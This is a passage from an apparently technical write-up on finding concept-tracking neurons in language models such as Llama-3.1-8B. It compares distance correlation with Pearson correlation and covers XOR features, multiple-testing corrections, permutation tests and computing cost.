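A Pearson screen with a cut-off of 0.3 would return two units at the low end of the count range, with negative correlations, and two at the high end, with positive correlations. A researcher could easily conclude that the model uses a monotone code, in which activity rises or falls steadily with the count, when it has a set of range detectors. Even a plot of the top unit's activations might not correct the mistake, because that unit is on only for the highest counts and so its activation never falls as the count rises.

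The two coefficients put these ten units in the same order, so distance correlation helps only when they are ranked against other units. The two units next to the middle have an |r| of 0.06, far below the chance maximum of about 0.15 for half a million unrelated units and 1,000 inputs. Their bias-corrected statistic C would average about 0.07, above the chance maximum of about 0.02. They would stand out from chance in a distance correlation screen but not in a Pearson screen. They could still be left off a short list of candidates, because a noisy linear unit with an r of 0.30 also has a dCor of about 0.27 if the data are normally distributed.

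Pearson correlation misses units that respond to counts around the average, which depends on the dataset. In a dataset with equal amounts of text at each line width from 15 to 150, low counts are more common than high ones, and the average is about 42. An on/off unit for counts of 35–55 would have an r of only 0.04, compared with 0.56 for one that covers 110–150. If every line were 150 characters wide, the average would be about 75, and Pearson correlation would miss units that respond around that count instead.

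Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found this bias in single feed-forward neurons. They gave 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, prompts such as "The number is 17" for numbers from 1 to 40. They then counted how many of each model's top 30 neurons had a bell-shaped response, with a peak inside the range. None did in any model when they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, but up to 43% did when they ranked them by how well a quadratic curve fitted held-out numbers.

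Llama-3.1-70B had the highest share. The five Qwen models with 4 billion or more parameters had no bell-shaped neurons in their top 30, but every model had hundreds or thousands among all its well-tuned neurons. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, these neurons tended to respond similarly when the prompt spelled the number out as a word. The average correlation between the response curves for digits and words was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. This suggests the bell-shaped neurons partly track the size of the number, not just particular digit tokens.

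Wu and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that a linear ranking returns no bell-shaped neurons by construction. They count a neuron as bell-shaped if a quadratic curve explains at least 15 percentage points more of its variance than a straight line does, and the curve peaks between 5 and 36. A neuron that follows an exact parabola with its peak at 30 would meet this definition and still have an r of about 0.88. The ranking returned no bell-shaped neurons probably in part because many nearly linear neurons ranked higher.

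The quadratic ranking can also miss units that respond to a narrow middle range. A unit that is on only for the middle tenth of the numbers, 19 to 22, would not count as bell-shaped, because a quadratic curve explains only about 14% of its variance. The 43% could therefore understate how many of the middle-tuned neurons a more flexible screen would find.

Some networks do have more units tuned to the ends of the range than to the middle. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) studied a recurrent network that learned the numbers from 1 to 10. About 28% of the units in one layer became steadily more active as the number increased, and 27% became steadily less active. More units peaked at 1 or 10 than at the numbers in between. If a shortlist contains mostly units tuned to the ends, the researcher can't tell whether the network is built that way or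 the screen missed other units without also searching for units that peak in the middle.

### Narrower ranges

Both coefficients fall as the range gets narrower, except that r is zero for a range in the middle. For an on/off unit, 2A − B − C is 1/6 in the middle and 2/3 at either end, whatever the width. Only the factor pq changes, and for small p it is almost proportional to the width. Halving a narrow range therefore divides any nonzero coefficient by about 1.4.

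| Share of the scale covered | Middle, r | Middle, dCor | End, \|r\| | End, dCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In the fast test by Shen and colleagues, a single middle unit that covers 10% of the scale would reach the 5% significance threshold, on average, with about 40 inputs. One that covers 1% would need about 360, and would be on for only three or four of them. Sampling the counts evenly gives each range inputs in proportion to its width, but narrower units still need more inputs in total.

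The width of a latent's range can also depend on the autoencoder. If a larger autoencoder splits one range into five, each new latent has a lower score even though the model hasn't changed. The fine splitting that Bhalla and colleagues describe would have this effect. It may not be a problem for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes. They did find some splitting by line width. Three latents covered roughly the same counts, but one was active at all line widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the end of the line. A screen against the character count alone would give the last two lower scores, because their activations also depend on line width.

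## Concepts that only combinations of units carry

Every unit described so far is individually related to the concept label, even when Pearson correlation does not detect it. But a label can also depend on two units together and on neither alone. A screen that scores one unit at a time misses such a pair, whichever coefficient it uses. Scoring groups of units can detect these combinations, but there are too many groups to try them all, and distance correlation loses most of its sensitivity to such combinations when the group is as large as a layer.

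### Exclusive-or

Suppose two units are each on for half of the inputs, independently of each other. The label is 1 if exactly one of them is on, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR).

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Label | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 25% |
| Off | On | 1 | 25% |
| On | Off | 1 | 25% |
| On | On | 0 | 25% |

The label is 1 half the time whether unit 1 is on or off, and the same is true of unit 2. Each unit is therefore independent of the label, so its true r, dCor and mutual information with the label are all 0. Collecting more data only brings the estimates closer to 0.

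Distance correlation does detect the two units when they are tested as a pair. Their activations on each input form a point in a plane. The points for two inputs with different labels are always 1 apart, while those for two inputs with the same label are either 0 or √2 apart, with an average of 0.71. In the formula for yes-or-no labels, A = 1 and B = C = 0.71, which gives the pair a dCor of 0.53.

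Both single-unit scores are exactly zero only if each unit is on for half of the inputs. If unit 2 is on for a share b of the inputs, the label is 1 with probability b when unit 1 is off and 1 − b when it is on. If each unit is on for 40% of inputs, each has a correlation of r = 0.20 with the label, and if each is on for 10%, the correlation rises to 0.62. Sparse autoencoder latents that are usually off would therefore each correlate clearly with the label.

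Under most other rules, the label depends on each unit individually, even when the units are balanced. Of the ten yes-or-no rules that depend on both of two units, eight are variations on "and" and "or", which give each unit an |r| of 0.58. Only exclusive-or and its opposite give zero. With graded activations, a label can also depend on each activation individually, as the products did in the simulations by Li and colleagues. But if the label records only whether the product of two independent, symmetric activations is positive, it is again independent of each activation.

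### Exclusive-or in language models

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features will often also linearly represent their exclusive-or (XOR). Marks (2024) tried to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* but ended up agreeing.

The experiment used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The label was whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a feature with no obvious use for predicting text. Marks trained linear probes on 80% of the statements, using the hidden state of LLaMA-2-13B after layer 14, and tested them on the rest.

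A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy on a balanced exclusive-or by computing "or" instead. Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect, here and in variations with other words. They still worked after Marks subtracted the separate averages of the negated and plain statements, which removes any linear signal for "not". When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat 75%, so the representation seems to come from training.

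The replies were less consistent. One commenter combined the Alice label with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model. Probes for each feature exceeded 90% accuracy, but probes for the exclusive-or reached at most 75%, a result the commenter described as low-confidence. Another reported that exclusive-or probes on Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. A third found a readable exclusive-or in small random networks only when the input repeated each feature many times.

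Commenters also noticed that some of Marks's probes scored below 50%. This probably happened because splitting a small, balanced dataset makes chance patterns in the training part reverse in the test part. That effect would lower accuracy, so it can't explain the nearly perfect scores. The evidence is good for simple features in one model but too informal to show how common such representations are.

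These results concern the exclusive-or of two concepts, which a screen can detect if any single unit carries some of it. If a direction in the hidden state correlates with the label, at least one unit must too, though that correlation may be small. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the direction of third-greatest variation, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

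The opposite mistake is also possible. If no statement in the dataset contains "not", the exclusive-or label is identical to the "Alice" label, so a unit that computes the exclusive-or would look like a perfect detector of "Alice". Including statements with and without "not" prevents this. Marks raised the same concern about probes, and found that probes for truth transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

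### Pairs and groups of units

A researcher who suspects a particular partner unit can easily check by splitting the inputs according to whether that unit is on. In the example with two units, splitting by unit 2 gives unit 1 an r of 1 in one half and −1 in the other, so an ordinary screen within each half would find unit 1.

When no partner is suspected for a neuron, the direct remedy is to score every pair. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs. At one millisecond per score, scoring the neurons individually would take under eight minutes, while scoring all the pairs would take more than three years. Restricting the search to pairs within the same layer leaves 3.3 billion pairs, which would take about 38 days.

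Screening first to reduce the number of pairs doesn't help. Keeping the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons leaves only 499,500 pairs, but the two units of a balanced exclusive-or rank no higher than irrelevant units, so the chance that both are kept is about one in 210,000.

Ranking pairs by dCor alone can favor pairs in which only one unit carries the concept. A pair made up of a unit that matches a balanced label exactly and an irrelevant balanced unit has a dCor of 0.82 with the label, compared with 0.53 for the exclusive-or pair. One such matching unit could fill the top of the list with hundreds of thousands of uninteresting pairs. Ranking pairs by how much they improve on their better member's own score would avoid this.

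Larger groups are useful when the researcher knows in advance which variables belong together. Li and colleagues replaced one active variable in a simulation with three yes-or-no variables that marked which quarter of its range it fell in, then scored the three as a group. With 5,000 variables and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, the shortest shortlist that included everything relevant had a median length of 7. This case was easy because each member of the group was also related to the response on its own. To detect an exclusive-or, both units have to be in the same group, and randomly dividing the neurons into groups of 100 would put a given pair together only about once in 4,600 attempts.

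### Screening in rounds

Fan and Lv proposed iterative SIS for variables that a single round misses. It works as follows:

1. Screen all the variables and choose a small set from the shortlist with a regression method that drops unhelpful ones.
2. Regress the response on the chosen set and keep the residuals, which are the part of the response that the set doesn't explain.
3. Screen the remaining variables against the residuals, add the best ones, and repeat.

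This can recover X₄ from their linear example, where its direct and indirect effects cancel. X₁, X₂ and X₃ do correlate with the response. If every pair of variables other than X₄ has a correlation of 0.5, the residuals from regressing the response on these three have a correlation of −0.49 with X₄, compared with −0.35 with an irrelevant variable.

Screening the remaining units against the residuals doesn't solve the exclusive-or. Regressing the label on unit 1 gives a slope of zero, so the residuals are the label minus its average, and unit 2 is still independent of them. Li and colleagues proposed an iterative version of DC-SIS in an earlier draft and reported encouraging simulations, but left its theory for later work.

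Scoring each candidate together with the units already chosen works better for exclusive-or. If unit 1 is in the set, adding unit 2 raises the set's dCor from 0 to 0.53, while adding an irrelevant unit leaves it at 0. One pass over the candidates is then enough to find unit 2. But unit 1 is hard to choose, because nothing distinguishes it in the first round, and starting from every unit in turn would mean scoring all the pairs again. Knockoffs, which compare each variable with a synthetic copy, are another way to take the other variables into account.

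### An example from particle physics

Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, used joint scoring to build a small classifier for jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The task was to distinguish jets from top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons. The data were 2 million simulated jets, and the candidates were 7,320 formulas describing how energy is distributed within a jet. The set began with three standard measurements: the jet's mass, its momentum across the beam, and an estimate of the mass of a W boson inside it. Each round had four steps:

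1. Train a small neural network to classify the jets from the features already in the set.
2. Keep only the jets for which its output is between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers call these the confusion set, because the current features don't settle which kind of jet they are.
3. Add each candidate to the current features in turn, and calculate the distance correlation between this enlarged set and the true label over the confusion set.
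4. Permanently add the candidate with the highest score, then return to the first step. Stop when performance no longer improves.

They used a version of distance correlation that doesn't change when the features are rescaled or linearly mixed. To save computing time, they calculated it on batches of 2,048 jets and averaged the results.

The table compares the final classifier with others. Background rejection is the total number of background jets divided by the number the classifier wrongly accepts, with the threshold set to accept 30% of top-quark jets.

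| Classifier | Background rejection | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nine selected formulas and the three initial features | 1,249 | 1,440 |
| All of the roughly 7,000 formulas | 844 | 237,000 |
| ParticleNet-Lite | 1,262 | 26,000 |
| ParticleNet | 1,615 | 366,000 |
| LorentzNet | 2,195 | 224,000 |
| PELICAN | 2,289 | 45,000 |

The small classifier matched ParticleNet-Lite, which has about 18 times as many parameters, but the larger networks did better when trained on all the data. With only 0.5% of the training data, the selected features roughly matched LorentzNet and outperformed ParticleNet. Das and colleagues summarise this as matching much deeper networks with ten features and a hundredth of the parameters, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. The low score for using all the formulas comes from a single training run with little tuning.

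In five runs, the algorithm always chose the same first six formulas, which raised background rejection to about 1,200. It then chose one of two pairs for the seventh and eighth, and a different ninth formula every time. A similar test on neurons would show where a shortlist stops being reproducible.

Joint scoring has a clear advantage over one-at-a-time ranking here, because a candidate that repeats what the set already contains adds little. But the study didn't test whether any selected formula was independent of the label on its own, so it isn't evidence that the method recovers exclusive-or features. A language model would also have about 60 times as many candidates in each round.

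### Why scoring a whole layer fails

Distance correlation accepts groups of any size, so it can score an entire layer at once. With realistic sample sizes, this score mostly reflects linear relations, although with unlimited data it would detect the concept in any form, even an exclusive-or.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, explain why. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum of squared differences, one for each coordinate. With many coordinates, this sum is nearly the same for every pair of inputs, and the square root is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. The distance is then approximately a constant plus a multiple of the sum. Double centring removes the constant and turns the squared differences into ordinary products of deviations from the mean, which are what covariance measures. For vectors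 X and Y with p and q coordinates, the result is

dCov² ≈ (1/τ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cov²(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where τ is a scaling factor that depends on the total variances of X and Y. The right-hand side contains only the linear relations between single coordinates.

The approximation has three main conditions:

- **Bounded coordinates.** The variance of every coordinate must stay above some fixed positive number, and its average square must stay below another.
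- **Limited dependence within each vector.** The squared distances must vary less and less, relative to their average, as coordinates are added. This can fail if a few common factors drive most of the coordinates.
- **Many coordinates and few samples.** Both p and q must grow, while the sample size n stays fixed or grows much more slowly. If each coordinate depends only on a fixed number of neighbours, n² must be small compared with p and q.

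In one simulation, X had independent normal coordinates and each coordinate of Y was the square of the matching coordinate of X. With 60 samples and a 5% significance level, the joint test detected the relation in 99.4% of trials with 5 coordinates but only 34.6% with 30. A test that summed the distance covariances of all the coordinate pairs detected it every time.

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference*, proved a complementary result for one type of purely nonlinear relation. The joint test detects such a relation with probability tending to one if p and q are equal and grow more slowly than √n. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 14,336 neurons, the linear approximation would require far fewer than 120 inputs, while this result would require far more than 200 million. These numbers are rough guides, because the theorems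 concern rates of growth. Neither theorem covers a label with a single coordinate, which is the usual case in screening.

The exclusive-or example can fill this gap. Suppose a group consists of independent, balanced on/off units. The table compares a label that equals one unit with a label that is the exclusive-or of two. For each label, it lists how many inputs it would take, on average, for the whole group's score to reach the 5% threshold in the fast test by Shen and colleagues.

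| Units in the group | One unit: dCor | One unit: inputs | XOR: dCor | XOR: inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | Under 10 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.56 | Under 10 | 0.14 | 140 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 28 | 0.023 | 5,600 |
| 14,336 | 0.09 | 340 | 0.0005 | 9.8 million |

For large groups of p units, the squared dCor is about 1/√p for the single unit and 1/(2p√p) for the exclusive-or. Both scores fall as irrelevant units are added, but the exclusive-or score falls by an extra factor of p. Zhu and colleagues identify the reason. Inputs with the same label differ in zero or two of the relevant units, while inputs with different labels differ in exactly one. The average number of differences is the same in both cases, so the average distances differ only because the square root is curved. Joint scoring was practical for Das and colleagues partly because their sets never grew much beyond a dozen features.

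Shen (2020), in *High-Dimensional Independence Testing and Maximum Marginal Correlation*, ran simulations with 100 samples in which five coordinates were each related to the label. As Shen added up to about a hundred irrelevant coordinates, the joint test quickly lost power for nonlinear relations, while a test using the highest distance correlation of any single coordinate kept almost perfect power. That maximum is in effect the top score in a DC-SIS ranking, so the ranking works well for units that have their own relation to the label.

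However, Shen also states that this maximum is zero only if the whole vector is independent of the label. The balanced exclusive-or is a counterexample. Its two units are independent of each other and have positive variance, as the theorem requires. Together they determine the label, yet both of their scores are zero. The sum that Zhu and colleagues recommend is zero for the same reason. Gao and colleagues give a simulated example in which that sum has less power than the joint test because much of the dependence lies in combinations of coordinates.

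## Screening every neuron of an 8-billion-parameter model

A screen of a whole language model scores hundreds of thousands of neurons, so some neurons unrelated to the concept will score well by chance. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in all, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released a written description of every neuron in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Calculating a distance correlation for every neuron takes minutes. Deciding which scores are too high to be due to chance is harder, and that decision largely determines how many inputs the screen needs.

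### Corrections for half a million tests

A test of independence converts a neuron's score into a p-value, the probability that an unrelated neuron would score at least as high. Many studies accept a relation when the p-value is below 0.05. If none of Llama's neurons had anything to do with the concept, an average of about 22,900 would still pass this threshold. Correlation between neurons doesn't change this average, but it makes false positives occur in clusters, so the actual number varies much more from concept to concept than it would if the neurons were independent.

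The problem already appears in small screens. Shen and colleagues tested 318 blood peptides for a relation with pancreatic cancer and found 19 with p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 16.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of about 1.1 in 10 million. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive, to at most 5%. This limit holds no matter how the neurons are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

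The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons. *Multiple testing* (2026) describes the procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/458,752, and selects the first k neurons. If 1,000 neurons pass, the cut-off is about 1.1 in 10,000, and about 50 unrelated neurons, or 5% of the 1,000, would pass it by chance. The cut-off is therefore looser for a concept that many neurons track.

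This guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or dependent in certain ways. In 2026, Edgar Dobriban found a counterexample for two-sided tests on correlated normal variables, which revived the question that Lei (2026) studies in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*. The counterexample is relevant here because the usual test of Pearson correlation is two-sided and neurons in the same model are correlated, but it doesn't show that the procedure fails on real activations.

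The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence between the p-values. It divides the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/458,752, which is about 13.6, so using it with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate is as strict as using Benjamini–Hochberg with a 0.37% limit. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) present refinements that keep the guarantee and have more power.

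Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the sensible choice for a shortlist that will be tested further by ablation or probing, because a few false positives do little harm. Bonferroni makes more sense when a researcher wants to claim that one particular neuron tracks the concept.

### The chi-square test

All three corrections need very small p-values, which the fast test by Shen and colleagues can produce without shuffling. The test rejects independence when nC + 1 exceeds the matching quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable). At the 5% level, the quantile is 3.84, so nC must exceed 2.84, the threshold given earlier. At the Bonferroni cut-off, it is 28.2, so nC must exceed 27.2.

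The table shows what this means for 1,000 inputs, with the corresponding cut-offs for Pearson correlation.

| Rule | p-value below | C above | \|r\| above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, if 1,000 neurons pass | 0.00011 | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, if 1,000 neurons pass | 0.000008 | 0.019 | 0.14 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00000011 | 0.027 | 0.17 |

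The proof starts from the behaviour of nC for unrelated variables in large samples. Its distribution approaches that of a weighted sum

Σ wᵢⱼ(Nᵢⱼ² − 1)

where the N's are independent standard normal variables. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the distributions of the activation and the label. Their squares always add up to 1, which keeps the variance at 2. If a single weight equals 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is exactly a chi-square variable minus 1. Shen and colleagues prove that this happens when both variables have only two values.

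Spreading the weight over several terms makes extreme values rarer. The probability of a large value x shrinks roughly like exp(−x/(2w)), where w is the largest weight, so it shrinks most slowly when one term has all the weight (w = 1). Far enough into the upper tail, that case has the highest probability of a false positive, so a cut-off taken from it is safe for every other case, but stricter than necessary.

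In simulations at the 5% level, Shen and colleagues found false positive rates between 2% and 5%. Kontemeniotis and colleagues found rates near 5% for most pairs of distributions, but 2–3% at most sample sizes when both variables had heavy tails. In the heavy-tailed case, Pearson's test had an even lower rate, 1–2% for samples of 2,000 or more.

We can calculate how conservative the test is further into the tail when the activation and the label are both spread evenly over a range. The largest weight is then 90/π⁴, or about 0.92, and the large-sample formula gives a real error rate of about a third of the nominal one at the Bonferroni cut-off.

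### The far tail

All published simulations of the chi-square test used the 5% level, but the Bonferroni cut-off is 458,752 times smaller, or about one in 10 million. The theorem guarantees validity only for "sufficiently large" samples and sufficiently small error rates. In the large-sample limit, a smaller error rate helps, because the single-weight case is the worst one far into the tail. But a sample large enough for the approximation to work at 5% may be too small at one in 10 million.

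As an extreme example, suppose a unit is on for 2 of 1,000 inputs and the concept is present in 10. If the unit and the concept are unrelated, the probability that both of the unit's inputs contain the concept is about 1 in 11,000. When that happens, C is about 0.148 and the chi-square p-value is below 10⁻³³. If all 458,752 units were like this and none were related to the concept, about 41 would still pass the Bonferroni cut-off.

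Pearson's test does even worse here. A single overlapping input gives an r of 0.22, above the cut-off of 0.17, and about 2% of such units have at least one overlap by chance. That would produce about 9,100 false positives.

Feed-forward neurons rarely output exactly zero, so this example fits sparse autoencoder latents better. But each Llama neuron's output is a product of two signals, which tends to have heavier tails than either signal, so a few inputs may still dominate a neuron's score. A simple precaution is to exclude units that are strongly active on only a handful of inputs. A more thorough check is to shuffle the label and count how many neurons still pass.

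### How many inputs the screen needs

For jointly normal data with a weak relation, C averages about 0.79r². A C of 0.027 therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.185, while Pearson's test needs only 0.167. Distance correlation needs about 22% more inputs than Pearson correlation to detect the same linear relation, for example about 3,400 instead of 2,800 when r is 0.1.

When the encoding is linear, distance correlation needs more examples than Pearson correlation because it also tests for nonlinear relations. How many more depends on the distribution of the data. If the activation and label are both evenly spread, C averages 0.9r² for a weak linear relation, and distance correlation needs about 7% more examples. If both have only two values, dCor equals |r| and no extra examples are needed. For normal data, some of the extra examples are needed because the chi-square test is conservative,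 and a cut-off based on shuffling could reduce their number.

Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of inputs needed much more than the choice of coefficient does. With distance correlation, the required nC rises from 2.84 for one test at 5% to 27.2 for a Bonferroni-corrected screen, so the same relation needs 9.6 times as many inputs. For Pearson correlation, the factor is about 7.3. The table applies these thresholds to some of the noise-free nonlinear units described earlier.

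| Unit | Inputs for one test | Inputs for all of Llama's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| On for the middle 10% of a scale | 40 | 380 |
| On for the middle 1% of a scale | 360 | 3,500 |
| Wave of period 10 over the numbers 0 to 99 | 900 | 8,800 |

These are again the sample sizes at which the average C reaches the cut-off. Real units also respond to other things and would need more inputs. Pearson correlation would not find the two range detectors with any number of inputs. For a researcher who suspects nonlinear encodings, needing 22% more inputs to find the linear ones with distance correlation is a small drawback compared with missing units like these.

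### Shuffling the label once for every neuron

A permutation test shuffles the label among the inputs many times, recalculates the score each time, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. It doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. If we count the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, the smallest possible p-value from 499 shuffles is 1/500. Each neuron would need more than 9 million shuffles to get below the Bonferroni cut-off. At a thousandth of a second per score, testing the whole model would take about 133 years on one processor.

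The permutation algorithm in the paper by Shen and colleagues doesn't count the real arrangement as one of the shuffles. If no shuffled score is higher than the real one, the p-value is zero, which passes any correction. With 499 shuffles, an unrelated neuron has a 1 in 500 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a screen of Llama would return about 900 false positives, each with a p-value of zero.

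The Westfall–Young method solves this by sharing the shuffles among the neurons:

1. Score every neuron against the real label.
2. Shuffle the label once, score every neuron against this shuffled label, and record the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step 999 times.
4. Keep the neurons whose real scores exceed the 50th highest of the 999 recorded maximums.

A false positive occurs only if the highest-scoring unrelated neuron exceeds the cut-off, and the recorded maximums show how high such a neuron scores by chance. The cut-off is therefore a 5% test of one quantity, the maximum, so a thousand shuffles are plenty however many neurons the model has. Even 19 shuffles would give a valid test, because if no neuron were related to the concept, the real maximum would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of the 20. But the cut-off would then depend heavily on which random shuffles were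 drawn.

The method also accounts for correlation between neurons. Shuffling the label leaves the table of activations unchanged, so two neurons that always fire together still do so in every shuffle and don't count as two chances of a false positive. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann proved in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) that no single cut-off can do noticeably better when there are many tests, few true relations, and correlation only within fairly small blocks. In their simulations, the method found 20% to 250% more true relations than a version of Bonferroni, with the largest gains when there were many tests and strong correlations.

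The saving in inputs may be more modest. Suppose Llama's neurons formed 10,000 groups, and all the neurons in a group always had the same score. The right p-value cut-off would then be about 5 in a million, and Bonferroni would hold the family-wise error rate to 0.1% instead of 5%. But the cut-off for C grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tests, so for 1,000 inputs it would only fall from 0.027 to 0.020, which would save about a quarter of the inputs.

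The method has two weak points. First, recording the highest C sets the same cut-off for every neuron, so a few rarely active neurons that often score high by chance can raise it for all the others. Meinshausen and colleagues record the smallest p-value instead, which avoids the problem if the p-values are accurate for each neuron. Chi-square p-values would not help, because they rank neurons in the same order as C. Second, the guarantee requires the scores of the unrelated neurons to have the same joint distribution in the real data as in the shuffled data. Two neurons that together encode an exclusive-or violate this condition, but a few such pairs among half a million neurons should make little difference.

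Shen gives a shortcut for the maximum that needs no shuffling. For the highest C among 458,752 neurons, the p-value is

1 − P(χ² < nC + 1)^458,752

At the 5% level, this cut-off is almost identical to Bonferroni's, and it is too strict when neurons duplicate one another. The theorem requires the number of neurons to grow more slowly than n², where n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, n² is only about twice the number of neurons in Llama, so the theorem gives little support for the cut-off at that size.

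*Fast computation of p-values for the permutation test* (Droz, 2018) gives a faster way to run separate permutation tests for Pearson correlation. It starts from a random shuffle and moves the labels along the list one place at a time, which gives n different arrangements. A fast Fourier transform then calculates all n covariances together in time proportional to n log n, instead of n². The arrangements aren't independent, but Droz proves that they are close enough to independent for the estimate to be about as accurate as one from n separate shuffles. The method relies on covariance being a sum of products of two lists, so it doesn't carry over directly to distance covariance, which compares pairs of inputs.

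### Tokens from the same document

Both the chi-square test and ordinary shuffling assume that the inputs are independent. Tokens from one document usually aren't, because they share a topic, a language and an author, and each token's activations depend on the text before it.

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 documents by language and uses 100 tokens from each. Suppose a neuron unrelated to language has activations with a correlation of 0.1 between any two tokens from the same document. The variance of its chance correlation with the label is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be with 100,000 independent tokens, so the data are equivalent to about 9,200 independent tokens. If all of Llama's neurons were like this, about 49,000 of them would pass a Bonferroni cut-off calculated for 100,000 independent tokens.

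Shuffling the tokens individually would not fix this. Meinshausen and colleagues require a shuffle to leave the data's distribution unchanged if no neuron is related to the label. In the real data, all 100 tokens of a document have the same language label. After such a shuffle, about half of them might be labelled French and the rest German. The shuffled scores would then vary far less than the real ones, and the cut-off would be too low.

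The solution is to shuffle the labels among documents, so that every token in a document gets the same new label. If many documents come from the same book or website, shuffling the labels among whole sources is safer.

Labels that change within a document are harder to handle. The researcher can exchange whole sequences of labels between documents of equal length, which preserves the order within each sequence. But if all the text has the same line width, character counts follow nearly the same sequence in every document, so exchanging them changes very little. Using one randomly chosen token per document avoids this problem but discards the other tokens.

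A screen that packs several documents into one input also needs an attention mask that prevents tokens from attending to other documents. Otherwise, the documents' activations will not be independent. Meta used such a mask when training Llama 3.

The number of documents also limits what separate permutation tests can find. If 13 of 26 documents have the concept, there are 10.4 million ways to assign the labels. Exchanging the two groups leaves the distance correlation unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 10.4 million. This is above the Bonferroni cut-off, so no neuron could pass, however many tokens each document has. The shared shuffle doesn't have this limit because it needs only enough arrangements to test one maximum at the 5% level.

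### Computing time

The definition of distance correlation uses every pair of inputs, which is 50 million pairs for 10,000 inputs. Storing the distances also takes so much memory that the direct method ran out at 4,096 inputs on the laptop Huo and Székely used in 2014. Their algorithm uses sorting instead and gets exactly the same answer.

The bias-corrected distance covariance depends on the distances only through three quantities: the total of each variable's distances, each input's own total distance to all the others, and the sum of the products |xᵢ − xⱼ| · |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs. Sorting gives the first two almost immediately. If α inputs have smaller activations than xᵢ and those activations add up to β, then the total distance from xᵢ to all the others is

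(sum of all x) + (2α − n)xᵢ − 2β

For the values 1, 2 and 4, the middle value has α = 1 and β = 1, so the formula gives 7 − 2 − 2 = 3, which is the sum of its distances to 1 and 4. After sorting, a single pass with running totals gives α and β for every input.

The products take more work. If input i has both a higher activation and a higher label than input j, or both lower, then

|xᵢ − xⱼ| · |yᵢ − yⱼ| = xᵢyᵢ + xⱼyⱼ − xᵢyⱼ − xⱼyᵢ

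If one is higher and the other lower, the right-hand side changes sign. So for each input, the algorithm needs only the number of inputs in the same order and the sums of their x, y and xy values. It sorts the inputs by activation, then re-sorts them by label by repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones. At each merge, running totals give the count and sums for inputs from the earlier list that have smaller labels. Each of the about log₂ n rounds of merging handles every input once, so time grows like n log n, while memory grows like n.

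In 2014, this took 0.74 seconds per neuron for 8,192 inputs. At that speed, screening all 458,752 of Llama's neurons would have taken almost four days. In 2025, Kontemeniotis and colleagues reported much shorter times on an ordinary laptop. The table shows their times multiplied by the number of neurons.

| Inputs | One score per neuron | Separate test with 499 shuffles per neuron |
|---|---|---|
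| 1,000 | 46 seconds | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | 8 minutes | 6 days |
| 50,000 | 1.7 hours | 47 days |

The 8-minute estimate is based on a rounded time of 0.001 seconds per score. A test with 499 shuffles took 1.13 seconds, or about 0.0023 seconds per score, so 17 minutes may be more realistic. The chi-square test adds almost no time because it needs only C and n.

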